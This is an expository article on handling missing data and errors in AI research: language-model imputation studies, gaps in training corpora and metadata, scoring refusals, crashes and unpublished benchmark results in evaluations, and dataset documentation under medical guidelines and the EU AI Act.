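Under every missingness mechanism, dropping incomplete records worked better than filling the gaps with zero-shot Qwen. With examples, the larger model's typical error was about the same as that of chained equations, but its intervals were narrower and missed the true value more often. Each run took about 15 minutes on specialised chips, while the statistical methods took a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The language models' results also varied by topic. On the worst survey, Qwen's intervals contained the true value only half the time, even with 100 examples, while those from chained equations contained it at least 86% of the time on all 14 surveys.

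The study covers only one kind of relationship, with missing values in one variable at a time. It tested open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*. They compared five language models with six other methods on 20 public datasets and nine synthetic ones, removing up to 20% of the values. On the public datasets, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the most accurate overall. With 20% of values missing completely at random, their average errors were 0.185 and 0.188 of a column's range, compared with 0.292 for chained equations. On the synthetic datasets, chained equations did better than the language models.

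Many of the public datasets were probably in the language models' training data. Mangussi and colleagues chose the datasets by asking Gemini for suggestions, and the list includes Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many tutorials. Memorized values would not help a model fill gaps in a company's private data. Familiarity with the datasets does not fully explain the results, though, because on two of the public medical datasets no language model beat the traditional methods under any condition.

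The two studies also measured different things. Mangussi and colleagues scored how close each guess was to the true value, a measure on which methods do best by always guessing the most likely value. Holtdirk and colleagues found that such scores are a poor guide to inference. In their tests, a decision-tree version of chained equations predicted individual answers best under MCAR and MAR, but its intervals contained the true value only 80% to 85% of the time.

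Repeated answers from a language model may not reveal its uncertainty. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered questions about 400 passages ten times each, with all, part or none of the passage available. For 41 passages, it was right with the full text but gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a passage about American football, it answered "Asian Football Confederation". If a model imputed values this way, the between-imputation variance *B* would be zero, and Rubin's rules would treat the wrong value as certain.

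Established multiple imputation is therefore the better default for inference. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that language models may be more useful for proposing how missing answers might differ from recorded ones, which an analyst could then test with delta adjustment. For prediction, a developer can hide some recorded values in their own data and compare how well each method recovers them. This only tests the methods on values like the recorded ones, and if the real gaps are MNAR, the missing values may differ.

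### Missing documents and metadata

The experiments above used tables or short questions, so applying these methods to the text that trains language models is mostly a proposal. The main obstacle is that a missing document leaves no empty cell. El Mir and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospital data, which they call "invisible" missing data. Patients who die before reaching hospital have no record there, so a survival model trained on hospital records does not account for them.

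Finding missing documents requires a list from outside the corpus, such as a library catalogue, a website's index of its own pages or a court's numbered list of cases. Crawl logs can also help separate pages that a site blocked from pages that the crawler never tried. If no list exists, two independent collections can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one crawler finds 800 of a site's pages, another finds 600, and 480 pages appear in both. The second crawler found 60% of the first one's pages (480/800), so if it found 60% of all pages, the site has about 1,000. Together the crawlers found 920, which leaves about 80 missing. The estimate is too low if the site has pages that neither crawler can reach, such as those behind a login.

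Weighting can also be used on a text corpus, but the corpus must contain some documents of each kind (positivity), because no weight can represent a language with no documents. If a catalogue shows that a corpus has 40% of a country's English-language newspapers but only 10% of its Swahili ones, each Swahili article could count four times as much. Heavy weights make a language model train repeatedly on the same few texts, which it may then memorise, so collecting more text is better where possible. Imputing whole documents makes little sense, since a generated article contains only what the generating model had already learned.

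Metadata, such as a document's date, author and licence, are closer to an ordinary table, and most of the procedure applies to them. When a page has no publication date, crawlers sometimes enter the download date, which is a disguised missing value. A blank licence may mean that nobody recorded it or that the work is in the public domain. Gaps can also be informative. If spam pages seldom name an author, a quality filter may learn to reject pages without one. It would then reject good articles if a newspaper changed its page layout and the crawler could no longer find the bylines.

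Multiple imputation could help with uncertain dates. Suppose a developer wants to train only on text from before 2020, and a model gives some undated pages a 70% chance of being that old. Filling in the most likely date would admit all of these pages, though about 30% would be too recent. To estimate how much old text the corpus contains, the developer could draw several dates for each page and combine the counts with Rubin's rules. If the cut-off is strict, it is safer to leave out the undated pages and check which kinds of text this removes.

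## Handling missing answers and scores in evaluations

In an evaluation, the missing value is usually the model's answer. A model may refuse a question or run out of time. Its reply may hit the length limit before the final answer, or arrive in a form the scoring program cannot read. The machine running the test can crash, or the company serving the model can reject the request. Testers must decide whether to count each of these as a wrong answer, and the decision can change which of two models scores higher.

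### Stating what the score should measure

Designers of clinical trials face the same decision when patients stop taking a drug. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes guidelines for drug regulators, asked trial designers to state an estimand, an exact description of the quantity the trial will estimate. An estimand specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure and how to handle events such as dropout.

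A patient in a trial might stop taking an antidepressant because of side effects. If the researchers want to know whether people can tolerate the drug and get better on it, stopping is a failure. If they want to know how well the drug would work in people who kept taking it, the patient's later score is missing, and the analyst has to estimate it.

Refusals by a model work the same way. If the question is how useful the model is, a refusal is a failure, because the user leaves without an answer. If the question is what the model knows, a refusal leaves that unknown, so the answer is a missing value. (In a safety test, a refusal may be the right answer.)

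| Event | If the question is usefulness | If the question is knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Failure | Missing |
| Timeout | Failure, if users face the same time limit | Missing |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | Failure, if users face the same length limit | Missing |
| Reply that the program cannot read | Failure, if other software has to read it | Missing until a person reads it |
| Crash of the testing machine | Missing | Missing |

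An estimand for a coding test might read: "the share of these 1,000 tasks that the model completes within 30 minutes on a machine with 8 GB of memory, counting refusals and timeouts as failures and rerunning tasks lost to faults in our equipment." Testers should write this before they see any results, because afterwards they will know which rule favours which model.

When a model declines to answer, testers who want to measure its knowledge can ask again and require a guess. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JMed48k*, a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams. When they removed the images from questions that relied on them, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes responded that the figure was missing instead of answering. The forced guesses indicated that these models really were uncertain. The main results still count the refusals as wrong, which slightly exaggerates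 how much the images help, because a model that guesses gets some answers right by luck.

### Sixty crashes in 1,000 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, passes 700, fails 240 and loses 60 to crashes.

| Treatment of the 60 crashes | Passes this assumes among them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0 | 70.0% |
| Exclude them | About 45 | 74.5% |
| Count them as passes | 60 | 76.0% |

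The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. The score on all 1,000 tasks lies between 70.0% and 76.0%, whatever the results on the 60 missing tasks would have been.

A rival model that finished every task and scored 73% leads by 3 points if crashes count as failures and trails by 1.5 if testers exclude them. The two would tie if the first model had passed exactly 30 of the 60 crashed tasks. Excluding the crashes assumes it would have passed about 45, which is optimistic if crashes mostly occurred on long or memory-intensive tasks that are also harder. If the rival had scored 69% or 77%, no assumption about the crashes could have changed the order, so it makes sense to compute the bounds on the first model's score before debating how to count crashes.

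The best remedy is to rerun the lost tasks, or a random sample of them. If a task crashes again on a working machine, the model's output may be the cause, for example a program that uses too much memory.

Retrying unreadable replies is riskier. For example, if a model is right half the time and all its wrong replies are unreadable, it will score 100% when testers retry until they get a readable reply.

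The bounds don't account for sampling error. An interval that accounts for both sampling error and the missing scores runs from about 67% to 79%. With 100,000 tasks and the same share of crashes, sampling error would almost vanish, but the bounds would still be 6 points apart.

When both models have missing answers, the bounds on the difference are wider. Suppose the rival has 730 passes, 250 failures and 20 crashes, so its score lies between 73% and 75%. The first model could then be anywhere from 5 points behind to 3 points ahead. Excluding crashes would give both models a score of 74.5% and hide this uncertainty.

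### When refusals are the finding

Sometimes a test should measure refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness. They used two sets of prompts, each with 30 prompts per nationality asked in two ways. The first set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76. The other two models never refused.

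Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring because they contain almost no text to score. In the second set, Llama refused 97% of the prompts about North Koreans and 55% of those about Americans. With the refusals discarded, Bias-Lexicon, a tool that counts loaded words, did not detect this disparity at all and gave the remaining replies about the two nationalities nearly equal scores, with a ratio of 0.98.

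Putting the refusals back made the measurement worse. Polite refusals contain few loaded words, so the ratio fell to 0.81 and North Koreans appeared to get better treatment. Two of the four model graders flagged most or nearly all replies, and the other two rated most refusals as unbiased. On HurtLex, another word list, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 1.50, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list.

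A better grader would not solve this problem, because it would still grade one reply at a time, and the disparity appears only when groups of replies are compared. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias in the answers the models gave. They would also separately count replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the first set, these were more common for Americans (28 of 160 answers) than for North Koreans (8 of 137), the opposite of the pattern for refusals.

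The filter that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 of Llama's refusals in the second set that had a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Until the researchers corrected the filter, it found 71 of the 91 refusals, and the ratio was 1.15 instead of 1.76. The other 20 would have been scored as answers. A person can catch faults like this by reading a random sample of the supposed answers. Kashif and colleagues searched the remaining replies for other refusal phrases and found none, but they did not check a random sample.

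The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three are far smaller than the leading models. Prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality.

### How published benchmarks treat missing answers

| Study | Refusals | Unreadable replies | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMed48k | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
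| AusClinBench | Never correct; reported separately | Excluded and reported | Excluded and reported |
| AMEL | No separate category | Excluded; effect on the result checked | Absent from the data |

Xun and colleagues count every missing answer as wrong, so that all models are scored on the same 12,484 questions and none can improve its score by skipping hard ones. This suits a licensing exam, where a blank earns no marks. But the rule also covers results that the researchers could not recover and timeouts at the company serving the model, so a model with an unreliable host will look less knowledgeable than it is.

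*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) separates the model's behaviour from the equipment's. It asks 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds, and the answer form lets a model decline. A declined question counts as neither correct nor a confident error, because software can pass it to a person. Models can rank differently depending on whether accuracy is calculated over all questions or only those answered. Kimi K2.6 declined 14.7% of questions and got 61.8% of all questions right, 7.5 points behind one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Kimi got 72.4% of the questions it answered right, compared with 69.9% for DeepSeek, and made confident errors on 23.5% of all questions, compared with 29.9%. With about 137 questions, these gaps could be due to chance, but they show how a cautious model can rank lower for accuracy and higher for safety.

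Excluding unreadable replies made little difference in AusClinBench because there were few of them. Counting them as wrong would have taken 1.2 points off Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% and 0.6 points off Claude Sonnet 5.5's 74.3%. Sonnet had given an answer and then a corrected one, so a person could have told which answer was final. Epstein left out two other models. The provider had rejected all 284 requests to one, and the other had returned empty replies to 67 of 284. Dropping the second model seems right, since its worst-case bounds would have been about 24 points apart.

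Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, checked the missing answers most carefully. Temkit asked 12 models for yes/no verdicts, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use, and measured whether earlier verdicts in the same conversation changed the next one. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, or −0.17 standard deviations. (The paper defines a negative value as a shift away from the earlier verdicts, but its text describes a shift towards them.) The scoring program could not find a yes or no in 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%), and Temkit excluded these.

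In the first check, 9.7% of replies were unreadable when the item came first in a conversation, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% when other items came before it, so the answers were not missing completely at random (MCAR). In the second check, two models had far more unreadable replies than the rest, Qwen3 30B (28.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%), largely because they hedged with phrases such as "This depends on". Leaving out Opus did not change the average effect, but the paper does not report the same test for Qwen3 30B.

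The third check was a pair of worst-case bounds. Temkit filled in every unreadable reply with the verdict that would shrink the effect most, then with the one that would enlarge it most. The effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32, so its direction is clear but its size is uncertain. The true effect may be closer to −0.32, because excluding hedged replies may have removed many of the cases with the largest shifts. A model that writes "This depends on" is probably unsure, and the effect was about twice as large on items where the models wavered.

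The first version of the scoring program had broader patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it wrongly scored many hedged replies as "no". Treating the two words equally changed 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes" and the measured effect from −0.14 to −0.17.

Excluding failed answers can also reverse a ranking in real data. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, tested models on literary and linguistic analysis with several wordings of each question. One model, Ministral Reasoning, produced nothing readable in 35.5% of cases. With failures scored as zero, it scored 19.3% and its sister model, Ministral Instruct, 27.9%. When the researchers excluded the failures, along with 23 questions on which every attempt had failed, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%.

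That lead is weak evidence that Reasoning is better when it works. Instruct averaged about 24% on the excluded questions, so they were slightly harder. If every failed reply could have scored anything from zero to full marks, Reasoning's score lies between 19% and roughly 55%. In an earlier run with the original wording, Reasoning left no answers blank, and human markers still gave it 29.7%, compared with 34.9% for Instruct. Different judges marked the two runs, so neither is conclusive, but a developer choosing a model would want to know about the failures either way.

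### Failures of the testing equipment

Crashes are common in tests of AI agents, which install software and run programs on a machine the tester provides. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic (2026) ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure problems caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limit and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one, a larger difference than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

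Most of that gain did not come from preventing crashes. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate, so most of the tasks that had crashed would probably have failed anyway. Excluding them would have made the model look better than it was. With still more resources, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points, as the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The resource limit is therefore part of what the test measures and belongs in the estimand. Its effect varies by benchmark; on SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points.

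A crash can also add records. In the AMEL study, a disk filled up partway through the tests of Qwen3 30B, and two copies of the restart program ran at once, leaving 2,186 duplicate results. Keeping the first result of each pair gave no significant effect for that model, but keeping the last gave a significant one. Counting records by model and condition after every restart would reveal lost results and duplicates.

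### Models that nobody ran on a benchmark

Whole scores can be missing too. No developer runs every model on every benchmark, so a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the table. Worst-case bounds are useless here because a typical model has 31 of the 133 scores, so the bounds on its average would be 77 points apart.

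Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps by low-rank completion. This assumes that a few underlying traits explain a model's results on all benchmarks. With two traits, each model has two numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each benchmark has two weights, *v*₁ and *v*₂:

predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

1. Convert each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
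2. Rescale each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculate the offsets.
3. Start with random weights for the benchmarks. Hold them fixed and choose the two numbers for each model that best fit its known scores.
4. Hold the models' numbers fixed and choose the best weights for each benchmark. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle. A small penalty on large values guards against overfitting.
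5. Use the formula to fill the empty cells, and convert the results back to percentages.

Suppose a model has an offset of 0.3 and numbers 1.2 and −0.5, a benchmark has weights 0.8 and 0.4, and the other terms are zero. The prediction is 0.3 + 0.96 − 0.20 = 1.06 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If that average is 0.4 on the converted scale and the standard deviation is 0.8, the prediction on that scale is 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.06 ≈ 1.25, which converts back to about 78%.

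Using two traits gave the lowest error in predicting hidden scores. The first trait is roughly general ability, and the second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two traits explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. But these parts are small, such as 11 models on 7 benchmarks, and two traits can easily explain most of the variation in so little data.

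In the main test, half of each model's known scores were hidden and predicted from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which benchmarks are worth running, but not to rank leading models that are only a point or two apart.

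A second test simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, the method learned only from older models and then received a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the method's error because the scores it received count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and the method receives ten of them, a third of the errors are automatically zero, and three-quarters of the real predictions have errors larger than the reported median.

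The same approach works for single questions. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the recorded answers and leave out the missing ones. This assumes the answers are missing at random (MAR). If a model tends to time out on questions it would have got wrong, its estimated ability will be too high.

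### Scores that developers chose not to publish

The usual mathematical guarantees for low-rank completion assume that every cell is equally likely to be filled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that this is false for their table, where popular models and popular benchmarks have far more scores. This unevenness may do little harm by itself. For example, if a company that sells a coding assistant publishes all its coding results, good or bad, the gaps in its scores depend on the subject of the benchmark, which the table records.

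Gaps that depend on the scores themselves, called missing not at random (MNAR), are much more damaging. Suppose a developer runs a new model on 20 benchmarks. It scores 5 points higher than other models of similar ability on ten of them and 5 points lower on the other ten. The developer publishes only the first ten. Completion will treat the model as 5 points better on every benchmark, so the predictions for the unpublished ten will be about 10 points too high.

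Testers cannot detect this error by hiding known scores. If a tester hides five of the ten published scores and predicts them from the other five, the predictions will be nearly perfect, because all ten were selected for publication in the same way. The 4.6-point error in the main test was also measured only on scores that someone chose to publish, and the error on unpublished scores could be much larger.

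How much this affects the table depends partly on who reported the scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos give conflicting figures. They say in one place that roughly half the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four-fifths come from the developer's own materials. Even outside scores can be selective if a leaderboard tests only the models that developers submit.

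The remedy is to run some of the missing evaluations. A tester could choose 40 empty cells at random, run those models on those benchmarks, and compare the results with the predictions. If the predictions average 4 points too high, the tester can lower the remaining predictions by the same amount, as in delta adjustment, and see whether any ranking changes. The sample must be random because testing only the cheapest benchmarks or the most accessible models would introduce a new selection bias. Testers cannot do this for models that developers have withdrawn or never released, or for benchmarks with private questions.

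## Documenting errors and gaps in a dataset

A developer who downloads a finished dataset usually cannot repeat the audits and reruns behind it, and has to rely on what its builders wrote down. To judge the dataset, the developer needs:

- the estimated error rate, its confidence interval, and how the auditors chose and checked the items
- the share of missing values in each field, separately for each group
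- the reason for each kind of gap
- the processing steps, in order
- the number of records excluded at each step, and why
- the version history

Readers can learn little from an error rate unless they know how the dataset was audited. For instance, the 59.4% error rate that OpenAI reported for SWE-bench Verified applied only to tasks that one of its models often failed.

### A filled-in record

The record below describes an invented dataset of messages from an appliance maker's customers. Each label indicates whether the message reports a safety hazard.

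| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contents | 12,000 messages from 2024 and 2025: 9,000 in English and 3,000 in Spanish |
| Exclusions | 1,200 of 13,200 collected messages: 700 duplicates, 300 with no text, 200 whose senders asked for deletion |
| Labels | Majority vote of three annotators; a separate file holds the individual votes |
| Wrong labels in version 1.0 | 4.5% overall (95% interval 3.1% to 5.9%); English 3.0% (1.3% to 4.7%); Spanish 9.0% (6.2% to 11.8%) |
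| Audit method | Two safety engineers relabelled 400 random messages in each language without seeing the labels. They found 48 errors, 39 of them missed hazards |
| Missing values | Age of the appliance: 720 English messages (8%) and 930 Spanish ones (31%). No gaps in other fields |
| Reasons for gaps | The Spanish form did not ask for the age until March 2025 (750 messages); customers left the question blank (900 messages) |
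| Processing | Conversion from HTML to plain text, then replacement of names with placeholders. Staff compared 60 random messages with the originals and found no faults |
| Versions | 1.0 (2 March 2026): first release. 1.1 (15 June 2026): 48 labels corrected |

Someone building a hazard alarm for Spanish-speaking customers can see from this record that about one Spanish label in eleven is wrong, twice the overall rate. The recorded reasons for the gaps are just as useful. Among customers whose form asked for the appliance's age, 8% left it blank in each language (180 of 2,250 in Spanish), so the form explains the whole difference in missing ages between the languages. Without that explanation, a user might conclude that Spanish-speaking customers were less willing to answer.

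The audit implies that the whole dataset had about 540 wrong labels. The engineers corrected only the 48 they happened to see, so about 490, or 4.1%, remain in version 1.1. The check on processing found no faults in 60 messages, which shows only that the fault rate is probably below 5%.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers have published guidelines for this kind of reporting since the 1990s. CONSORT, the guideline for clinical trials, includes a participant flow diagram that shows how many patients the researchers assessed, enrolled, lost and analysed, with reasons for the losses. STROBE (2007) covers observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning treatments. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome.

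The best-known format for documenting datasets in machine learning is the datasheet, a list of questions for dataset builders to answer. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components.

*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework specific to medical training data. It is based on a systematic review that identified 2,362 studies and included 62. The framework has 15 dimensions of data quality in five groups: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency.

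| | STROBE | TRIPOD+AI | Datasheets | METRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | How researchers measured each variable; likely direction and size of any bias | Quality checks on the data; qualifications of people who judged subjective outcomes | Known errors and sources of noise | Device error; human-induced error, including noisy labels |
| Amount missing | Number of people with missing data for each variable of interest | Amount of missing data, by data source where relevant | Whether individual records lack information | Completeness |
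| Reasons and treatment | How the analysis dealt with missing data | How the analysis dealt with missing data; reasons for omitting any | Why the information is missing | Whether gaps are themselves informative |
| Exclusions | Numbers at each stage, with reasons | Flow of participants through the study | Cleaning steps, but no count at each step | No item |
| Corrections | No item | No item | Errata, planned updates and support for old versions | No item |

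The medical guidelines cover counts in more depth than datasheets do, but they cover later changes in less depth. The difference is probably because a medical paper reports one finished analysis, while other people may use a dataset for years. A dataset builder could reasonably combine the two by adding a flow diagram and a table of missing values to a datasheet.

None of the four explicitly calls for an error rate with a confidence interval. A builder can truthfully answer the datasheet question about errors with "none known" if nobody has looked. METRIC lists things to investigate, which Schwabe and colleagues call "awareness dimensions", and deliberately leaves out data management. They found that machine-learning studies of data quality usually examine only one or a few dimensions, often by replacing correct labels with random wrong ones. Results from such studies may be too reassuring,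 since systematic errors can damage a model more than random ones.

### What researchers actually report

Early surveys found that papers left out many details about their datasets. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 study of papers that trained models on Twitter data. Among papers with a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were, 55% gave the number of labellers, and 11% released the dataset. None reported how much crowd workers earned.

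The 2021 study extended the method to papers from 2013 to 2018 in the life sciences, physical sciences, social sciences and humanities. Seven people answered up to 15 questions about each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. For some questions, "no information" was among the most common answers. Geiger and colleagues could see only what the papers reported, so some research teams may have labelled their data carefully without describing how.

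Newer surveys of text datasets are more encouraging. Jan-Christoph Klie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and judged the quality management good or excellent in most of them and subpar in 30%. They also found that researchers often miscalculated annotator agreement and error rates, so a published error rate may be wrong.

Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for use, which covers limitations, had the least text. A completed section is weak evidence of quality, because it may contain only one vague sentence.

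A medical guideline does not guarantee good reporting either. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers on clinical prediction models built with machine learning against the original 2015 TRIPOD guideline. The typical paper met 39% of the items, and only about 4% of papers adequately reported the flow of participants.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or as safety components in medical devices. Under *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, the data used to train, validate and test a system must suit its purpose, represent the relevant cases well enough and be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for that purpose. According to a recital in the law's explanatory preamble,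 this includes the labels (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

The qualifications matter because no large dataset is free of errors. The Commission's plain-language summary omits them, but the summary has no legal force. The article sets no acceptable error rate, and what is acceptable depends on how the data will be used. A 9% error rate in Spanish labels might be tolerable in a tool that sorts messages by topic, but not in one that selects which hazards a person investigates.

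Article 10 also requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, stating what the data are supposed to measure, and identifying gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them. If a system does not involve training a model, the rules apply only to its test data.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare, including, where relevant, datasheets on the origin and selection of training data, labelling procedures and cleaning methods. It does not specifically mention error rates or missing values by group, but a provider would struggle to show compliance with Article 10 without reporting them. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for this documentation and argues that existing templates lack the detail needed to understand a complete system.

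None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act and cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. It also lets small and medium-sized companies submit the documentation on a simplified form. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

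### The unfinished European standard

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for such standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research.

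prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, is the standard that matters most for Article 10. Its scope includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 draft that had separate chapters on annotations, releasing a dataset, and maintaining and retiring it.

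In February 2026, the working group aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under development. The Parliament's October update lists every AI Act standard as under development except the one on quality management.

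CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how the two bodies can publish a draft without a further formal vote if the enquiry on it is positive, and deal with comments in the next version. This could save time, but the first edition of the dataset standard might leave known objections unresolved. The enquiry on the quality management standard drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed to win enough support.

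### Accuracy and completeness in ISO/IEC 5259

An international series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, is already available. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* describes Part 2 as a set of quality measures with guidance on reporting them. Part 3 covers data quality management but does not define detailed methods or metrics, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*. Part 4 includes guidance on labelling, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*.

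Part 2 builds on the definitions in an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012. Accuracy is the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of what they are meant to record, in a particular context of use. It has two forms:

- **Syntactic accuracy** means that a value is one of the permitted ones. The label "hazrd" fails.
- **Semantic accuracy** means that the value is right. "No hazard" on a message about a burning plug is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong.

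Software can check syntactic accuracy in every record, but checking semantic accuracy requires a reference standard and usually an audit. A claim that a dataset is "99.9% accurate" is therefore uninformative unless the builder says which kind of accuracy it refers to.

Completeness is the degree to which records have values for all the expected attributes. Builders can calculate it for a single field, a whole record or the labels. In the invented dataset, the appliance's age is 86% complete, since 1,650 of 12,000 values are missing. Entering zero for the 750 customers whose form had no question about age would raise completeness to 92.5% but make the data worse. Completeness also doesn't show whether values are missing at random (MAR), so builders should report the reasons for the gaps alongside it.

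On 26 November 2026, Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reported that, according to China's National Data Administration, European bodies had adopted Part 4, whose development Chinese experts led. An adopted European standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU also publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

### Correcting a released dataset

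The original builders are best placed to issue corrections because they control the official copy. But they may have changed jobs or run out of money, and outsiders often find the errors. Larson and Leach corrected RVL-CDIP, a dataset that other researchers had built, and Zhai and colleagues released their revision of Humanity's Last Exam under a new name, HLE-Verified. Competing corrections of one dataset can confuse users. Outsiders can reduce this confusion by publishing a list of changes that the builders can check and merge, with each item's identifier, old value, new value and the reason for the change.

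A corrected dataset needs a new version number, and the old version should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results. Researchers should state which version they used for every score they publish. If an old score can't be updated by rescoring saved answers or rerunning the model, it should stay on the record, marked with the old version and left out of rankings based on the new one.

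Uncorrected copies of a dataset persist partly because its builders seldom know who has downloaded it, so they cannot notify everyone. Developers also copy faulty examples into new benchmarks, as Land and Bikel found with errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Researchers may keep using the old version because switching makes their results harder to compare with earlier ones.

Even withdrawing a dataset may not stop its use. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. The builders of two, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after ethical criticism, but copies and derived datasets remained available, and researchers kept publishing papers that used them. A correction probably spreads even more slowly than a withdrawal, because it attracts less attention and leaves the old file usable.

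### Whether documentation becomes a formality

Critics object that builders will fill in forms to satisfy a journal or regulator without examining their data any more closely. A long datasheet may make a poor dataset look trustworthy. The AI Act could make this worse, since companies will want documents that show compliance and may prefer not to look for errors they would then have to report.

A randomised trial in animal research supports the objection. Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues (2019) assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to the usual process or to one that also required a completed checklist for the ARRIVE reporting guideline. No accepted paper in either group met the guideline in full. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, the housing and care of the animals.

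Evidence from clinical trials is somewhat more favourable. Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering more than 16,000 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed the guideline reported 25 items more completely than papers in other journals did, though the difference was statistically significant for only five of them. The comparison was not randomised, and journals that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful authors.

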